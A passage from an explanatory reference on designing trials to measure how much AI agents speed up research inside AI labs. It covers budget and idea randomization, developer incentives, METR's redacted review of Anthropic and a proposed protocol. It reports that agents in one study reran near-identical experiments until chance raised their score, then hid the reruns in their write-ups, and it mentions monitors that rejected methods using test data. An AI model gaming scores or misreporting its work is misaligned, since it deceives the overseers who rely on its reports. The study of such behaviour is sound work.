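| Current or frozen older agents | Task or research question | Score after a fixed time and budget | How much have the agents improved? | The old agents work in a lab that has been adapted to the new ones |
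| Human input | Project | Quality of the result | What do people still add? | Doesn't show what AI adds |

### Random budgets

With three or more budgets, a lab can trace a dose-response curve, which shows how output changes with the amount of treatment. Suppose it randomly assigns 80 researchers to daily AI budgets of $100, $400 or $1,600, and the groups average 120, 140 and 160 units of output. Raising the budget from $100 to $400 adds 20 units, but adding another 20 takes a further $1,200. A trial that only switched AI on or off would not show where additional spending stops being worthwhile.

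As with a doubled usage limit, the result doesn't show AI's total contribution, and extending the curve downward doesn't help. Output rises by 20 units whenever the budget quadruples, which implies 100 units at $25 and 80 at about $6, but the formula is undefined at a budget of zero. Output without AI could be 110 units or 40, and the data would fit both equally well.

Both people and agents may use less than their assigned budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents $3,000 each in credits for running the model and told them to use the credits, but the agents left more than half unspent. The lab should therefore record actual use alongside the assigned budget, and pay for that use separately from experiment compute.

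The differences in output between budgets may be too small to detect. If individual output varies as much as team output did in the earlier power calculations, and past output again predicts half the variance, the minimum detectable effect with 80 researchers per group is a ratio of about 1.37. In the example, output at the highest budget is only 1.33 times output at the lowest. The lab would probably need a wider range of budgets, but researchers who now spend thousands of dollars a day would object to a limit of $100 almost as much as to losing AI.

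### Random assignment of ideas

Labs have more ideas than they can test, so ideas are a convenient unit to randomize. The lab would first collect a list of proposals, each described clearly enough for someone else to carry out. It would then sort them by topic and randomly assign half of each group to a human-led team and half to an agent-led pipeline, with the same compute and the same deadline. Staff who didn't know which side had produced a result would rerun it. The comparison is about who makes the decisions, so people on the human-led side could use AI as they normally do, and few would have a reason to refuse to take part.

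*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a related experiment that randomized whether an expert or an AI wrote a research proposal, but not who carried it out. The 43 participants, all researchers in natural language processing, picked their preferred topics and were each randomly assigned a proposal within them. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the proposal and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

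| Average overall score out of 10 | AI's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| As proposals | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| After execution | 3.4 | 4.0 |

After execution, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly further than those of the experts' ideas. The AI was a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason for a lab to judge finished work rather than proposals. Si and colleagues found the experts' lead after execution statistically significant when they treated each of the 181 reviews as a data point, but not when they treated each of the 43 ideas as one. The ideas were the units that were randomly assigned.

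A lab that compares agents with people at equal compute has to decide whether the allowance includes the compute used to run the agents. If it does, the agents have less left for experiments than the people do. The lab must also choose whether to count successes per idea or per dollar. Suppose people succeed with 30% of their ideas and agents with 15%, but agents can try four ideas for the price of one human-led project. The agents then have half as many successes per idea but twice as many per dollar. A lab that is short of researchers should care more about successes per dollar, while one that is short of compute should care more about successes per idea.

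The types of idea on the list will also affect the answer. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Because the list exists before the trial starts, this design can't show whether agents would have come up with better ideas.

### Current agents against a frozen older system

A lab can also keep a complete copy of an older agent system, including its software, instructions and permissions, and give it the same research questions as the current system. If the lab kept only the old model and ran it in the new software, the comparison would not measure what the new software had added.

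Unlike a person, an agent can attempt the same question twice without remembering the first attempt, as long as the lab clears its notes, so each question can serve as its own control. People who work with the agents do remember, so *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends giving a task to a different engineer each time.

New models can have a form of memory, however, if their training data included the answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its training data probably included the paper, and it built its method from a partial reconstruction of the published one. A comparison with an older model that wasn't trained on the paper would have overstated Astra's inventiveness. A lab can avoid this by using questions from its own unpublished work.

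The frozen system will also become harder to compare fairly with newer ones. If the lab rewrites its documentation and tests to suit new agents, the old agents may do worse than they did when they were new, and the comparison would then exaggerate the improvement.

### Removing people instead of AI

The remaining comparison removes the people but keeps the agents. It is directly relevant to the other way of reaching Anthropic's threshold, which is the ability to replace its research staff.

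Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, came close to running it. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and tried each method for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the results, and a monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

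Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance helped by comparing 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. The ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one.

The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven faults for which researchers had proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and there were only about four human ideas per fault, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

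In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that guidance did help. They gave each of nine agents a different direction and let another nine choose their own. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended with higher scores, because the others soon converged on a few approaches. The newer project used a different model and a different problem, so its model may need less guidance, or its problem may have called for less variety.

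Both projects still relied on people to choose the problems, build the tests and write the rules, and the agents read papers that people had written. The comparisons removed only one human contribution, the choice of a starting direction.

The lab also can't calculate AI's contribution by subtracting the people's contribution from the total. Suppose a project scores 10 with people and agents together, 9 with agents alone and 4 with people alone. Removing the people lowers the score by 10%, so subtraction would credit AI with 90%, but removing the agents lowers the score by 60%. On another project, neither people nor agents may get anywhere alone, so removing either would lower the score by 100%.

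People also matter more in some kinds of research. The agents in both projects could submit a method and get back a score, so they could tell whether they were improving. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and no such score. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The authors knew that AI had written them, which may have made them harsher, but a second attempt at one paper with a different model and different software failed in much the same ways. The agents settled for weak evidence and stuck with unpromising approaches even after automated reviewers had pointed out the problems.

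AI agents can fail at research even when a numerical score measures their progress. In a test by Owen and Bye, two models that had not seen the paper describing a technique each got 3,000 hours of processor time. The better one achieved 15% of the technique's published gains, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. A lab that removes people from a project therefore still needs people to check the outcome. It should also choose the projects at random from all its work, because a trial limited to problems with a quick, reliable score could make its researchers look almost unnecessary.

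## Whether AI developers could run credible trials

An AI developer could run a better trial in its own lab than anyone else could, because it controls which projects are included, who gets a model, what the logs record and how much compute each team has. But it can bias the result through its choice of projects, and it has a stake in that result, so outsiders have reason to doubt what it reports.

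### What developers can do that outsiders can't

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They sorted the reported difficulties into nine kinds and rated how far each arises from the nature of language models rather than from trials in general. The first two columns below give their list and ratings, and the third is an assessment of how an AI developer would fare.

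| Difficulty | Specific to AI? | A developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the treatment the same throughout | Yes | Can freeze the model and the software around it |
| Choosing a control condition | Partly | Can withhold a model that nobody can get elsewhere |
| Differences in skill with AI | Partly | Has records of how much each person uses it |
| Interference between groups | Partly | Can log contacts, but all its teams share code |
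| Participants' expectations | Partly | Can hide which model people have, but not whether they have one |
| Measuring the outcome | Slightly | Records most work, though not its value |
| Recruiting participants | Slightly | Already employs them |
| Documenting the study | Slightly | Can record everything, but may not publish it |
| Interpreting the result | Slightly | Knows the lab best, but has a stake in the answer |

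"Partly" means that other fields have faced the problem but their usual remedies are inadequate for AI. Only one difficulty has the top rating, and developers can largely solve it because they decide when their own models change.

A lab can also run an experiment while losing little work by releasing a new model to its teams in phases, in random order. In the earlier example of a lab whose keen half gains 40% from a model and whose other half gains 10%, suppose 15 of the 30 teams get it six weeks before the rest. Giving it to the keen teams first would yield 13.5 more team-weeks of work than choosing the order at random. That is less than 1% of what the 30 teams produce in a year, and the lab would lose even less if it couldn't tell in advance who would gain most. However, Paskov and colleagues offer phased rollouts as a remedy for only two of their nine difficulties.

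Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues tried several times to recruit more. They think companies' limits on disclosure explain this better than a lack of interest. The interviewees described 16 studies but didn't expect three of them to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. AI developers may therefore have run trials on their own staff that outsiders don't know about.

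### Which result a developer would want

A developer's safety policy can give it a reason to prefer a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. If Anthropic finds that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, it may have to accept outside review and, in some circumstances, delay a model.

Investors give an AI developer a reason to prefer a high estimate of how much AI tools speed up its research. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published its figures on code output days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them. A high estimate also helps to sell coding tools and recruit researchers. It can even support a call for caution. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September, he put AI's growing role in building AI first among his concerns.

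A developer might prefer to publish nothing, because the results could help its competitors. If they saw a large effect, they would have reason to spend more on automating research, and they could use a breakdown by type of research to decide where to start. The staff taking part also have a stake in the result, since many want to keep their tools and those who own shares gain if the company seems to be making fast progress.

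Readers can't correct for bias by treating a developer's figure as an upper or lower limit when the company wants a low figure for one audience and a high one for another. The developer could also mislead them without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it runs five trials of a tool that has no effect, each with 15 teams in treatment and 15 in control, and adjusts for past output. Under the assumptions of the earlier power calculations, the highest of the five estimates will be about 1.35 times on average and the lowest about 0.74 times. By publishing only one of the trials, the developer could show either a substantial gain or a serious loss.

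### What happened when METR looked inside Anthropic

Anthropic has taken some steps to let outsiders check its claims. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data.

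METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

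Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the redacted information was commercially valuable and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

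Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its team was not unanimous about the pace, and Anthropic's staff had no common view of how much of it was due to AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both groups disagreed despite having seen evidence that the public hasn't. Publishing all of it would let others check METR's reasoning but probably wouldn't settle how much AI contributed, which is a good argument for running a trial.

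Anthropic has been less secretive about other subjects. It could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Research speed is more sensitive because evidence about it can help a rival. But the headline result of a trial would reveal much less than METR's evidence probably did. A competitor who reads that a new model made teams 1.3 times as productive learns that the model is useful, but not how to build it or what the teams did with it.

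### The public and private August reports

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering the period up to July 15, said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

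The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate but omitted how close it was to 2. If the best estimate were 1.97, with a typical error of 10% in either direction, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would reduce that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a good summary. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

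METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, twelve weeks after reading that the threshold had not yet been crossed. Anthropic, which judged whether the threshold had been crossed, had also changed its definition since the February report.

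A developer could report only that a trial's effect fell below some limit. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error and an estimate of 1.1 with a narrow one would then look identical. Readers need the estimate and its confidence interval, and the developer needs to set the limit before seeing either.

### A randomized rollout that MIT disavowed

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a trial much like the ones an AI developer might run. A large, unnamed American company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to the 1,018 scientists in its research lab, with different teams getting it at randomly chosen times. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents,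 and that the best scientists gained far more than the rest. The paper got wide press coverage, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor. They took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT by then. MIT cited student privacy law and didn't disclose the review's findings, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

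Readers of the paper couldn't examine the data or contact the company, so they had to trust one person's account of a confidential dataset. The paper's methods would have reassured them, since a rollout in random order is about the best design available, but somebody who knew the field raised doubts.

Hiring an outside statistician only to analyze a spreadsheet would leave much of this problem in place. If someone had altered or dropped records before handing over the file, even a careful analysis would give the wrong answer. An outside analyst needs to make the random assignments and keep the list of them, copy the logs from the systems that produced them, and talk to participants. The analyst can then spot-check the records. If 5% of them are false, tracing 60 random ones back to their source gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

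Fabrication is less likely at a large lab than in a single-author paper, because hundreds of employees would know whether the trial had taken place. Ordinary mistakes and convenient omissions are more realistic worries. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR (2026) caught this and prepared an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

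### What reporting standards ask for

Medicine has had a standard checklist for reporting trials, known as CONSORT, for decades, and an extension for medical AI adds 14 items on matters such as which version of the model the researchers tested. Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for trials of AI in general. They want the strength of a study's causal claims to depend on how much others can verify, and they distinguish four levels:

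| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The researchers state whether they registered a plan, shared data and so on |
| Sharing | They deposit the plan, data and code where others can use them |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that the plan predates the data and that the code produces the reported results |
| Repeatability | Others get similar results from the same data, from a different analysis of it, or from new data |

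Kelly and colleagues justify asking for so much by citing evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences hold up on new data, and that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, but an AI developer might offer the third without the second. It might let a trusted analyst verify everything, but it won't deposit its researchers' logs in a public archive. That still seems far better than disclosure alone, as long as the company presents the result as confirmed by one analyst. Outsiders also can't repeat the trial on new data, because nobody else has the same staff and unreleased model. The closest substitute is for another developer to run a similar trial.

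Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is premature because AI companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A registered trial would produce a standardized claim, such as "Access to this model raised team output by 30% over eight weeks, with this margin of error." An analyst can check that against logs, which isn't possible with "AI is making our research significantly faster."

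### Results that arrive late

A careful trial can be out of date by the time its results are published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. AI developers launched four frontier models during the trial, and the results appeared the following February. The title specifies that the results are for mid-2025, but a policymaker who wanted to know how much the models of February 2026 could help a beginner still had no answer.

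The delay could be just as long inside a lab. If a trial lasts eight weeks, the analysis takes four and the company holds back the result for another twelve, the public gets it 24 weeks after the trial starts. By then, a lab that gave its staff a new model every eight weeks would be three models past the one they had at the start.

Most of the delay in reporting a trial's results is avoidable. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published it, with redactions, a week later. If the lab and its analyst write the analysis code before the trial starts and test it on last year's records, they can have an estimate within days of the trial ending. An old result also keeps some of its value because the lab can use it to correct later surveys of its staff.

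### A protocol that a developer could follow

The protocol below is this reference's own proposal. It combines parts of the designs discussed so far, and assumes the hypothetical lab of 30 teams is about to give its staff a new internal model. The lab first exempts six teams whose work it can't risk delaying, which leaves 24.

1. The lab and an outside analyst write down the main outcome, the analysis, the exemptions and what they will publish. The main outcome is a weighted index of each team's finished work, with a sample graded by people who don't know which model the team had. They keep the plan confidential but publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.
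2. The analyst sorts the 24 teams into pairs with similar past output and similar work. A public random number, generated after the fingerprint appears, determines which team in each pair gets the new model first.
3. Twelve teams get the new model at once, and the other twelve keep the previous one for eight weeks. The lab freezes both models. Every team has a fixed compute quota, and the compute that its agents use counts against it.
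4. The analyst reads the logs directly, traces a random sample of records to their source, and counts every team in its original group, whatever its members do later.
5. Twelve weeks after the trial ends, the analyst publishes the estimate, its confidence interval, how many people broke the rules and every departure from the plan. The names of teams, their research topics and the amounts of compute stay secret.

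The analyst should own no shares in the developer and should receive a fixed fee in advance, so that neither the size of the effect nor the developer's reaction changes the payment. The developer can stop the trial early, but the analyst then publishes that fact and whatever estimate the data allow. This prevents the developer from running several trials and reporting only the one it likes.

The twelve-week delay is a concession to competition, but it makes oversight harder. Brinsa argues that whether oversight happens is decided between an advance inside a lab and its disclosure. The developer should therefore send the full result immediately, in confidence, to whoever reviews its risk reports, and to a government agency if one has the authority to receive it. Mowshowitz has already endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, and a developer might prefer a routine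 it helped design to a subpoena.

All but the last of these steps would require little more of Anthropic than it has already allowed METR to do. Under the terms of METR's assessment, the company decided what to redact after it knew what the evidence was. The last step would require it to list the categories of secret information before the draw and give up the right to withhold the estimate. A developer that refused only this step could still learn a lot from the trial, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the results it chose to release.

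The trial would give only a rough estimate of how much the new model adds to a team's output over the previous model, in that lab, during the first eight weeks and with compute held fixed. With the spread of output assumed earlier and an adjustment for past output, a comparison of 12 teams with 12 would usually detect an effect only if the new model multiplied output by about 2.2 or more. If the estimate showed no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.57 to 1.76 times the previous model's level. That result would refute a claim that the new model had doubled output, but not a claim that it had raised output by a third.

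Repeating the protocol for six successive models and combining the results would lower the minimum detectable effect to an average increase in output of about 1.4 times per model. Even if the combined estimate showed no effect, the interval would extend to an increase of 1.26 times per model, which would compound to a fourfold increase over the six models.

Even a precise result would leave out what the staff could do with no AI, anything the exempted teams gained, and improvements in shared code that helped both groups equally. Since the quotas are fixed, it would also miss any extra compute the lab bought because its researchers had become faster. And it would measure team output, which someone would still have to convert into a pace of AI progress.
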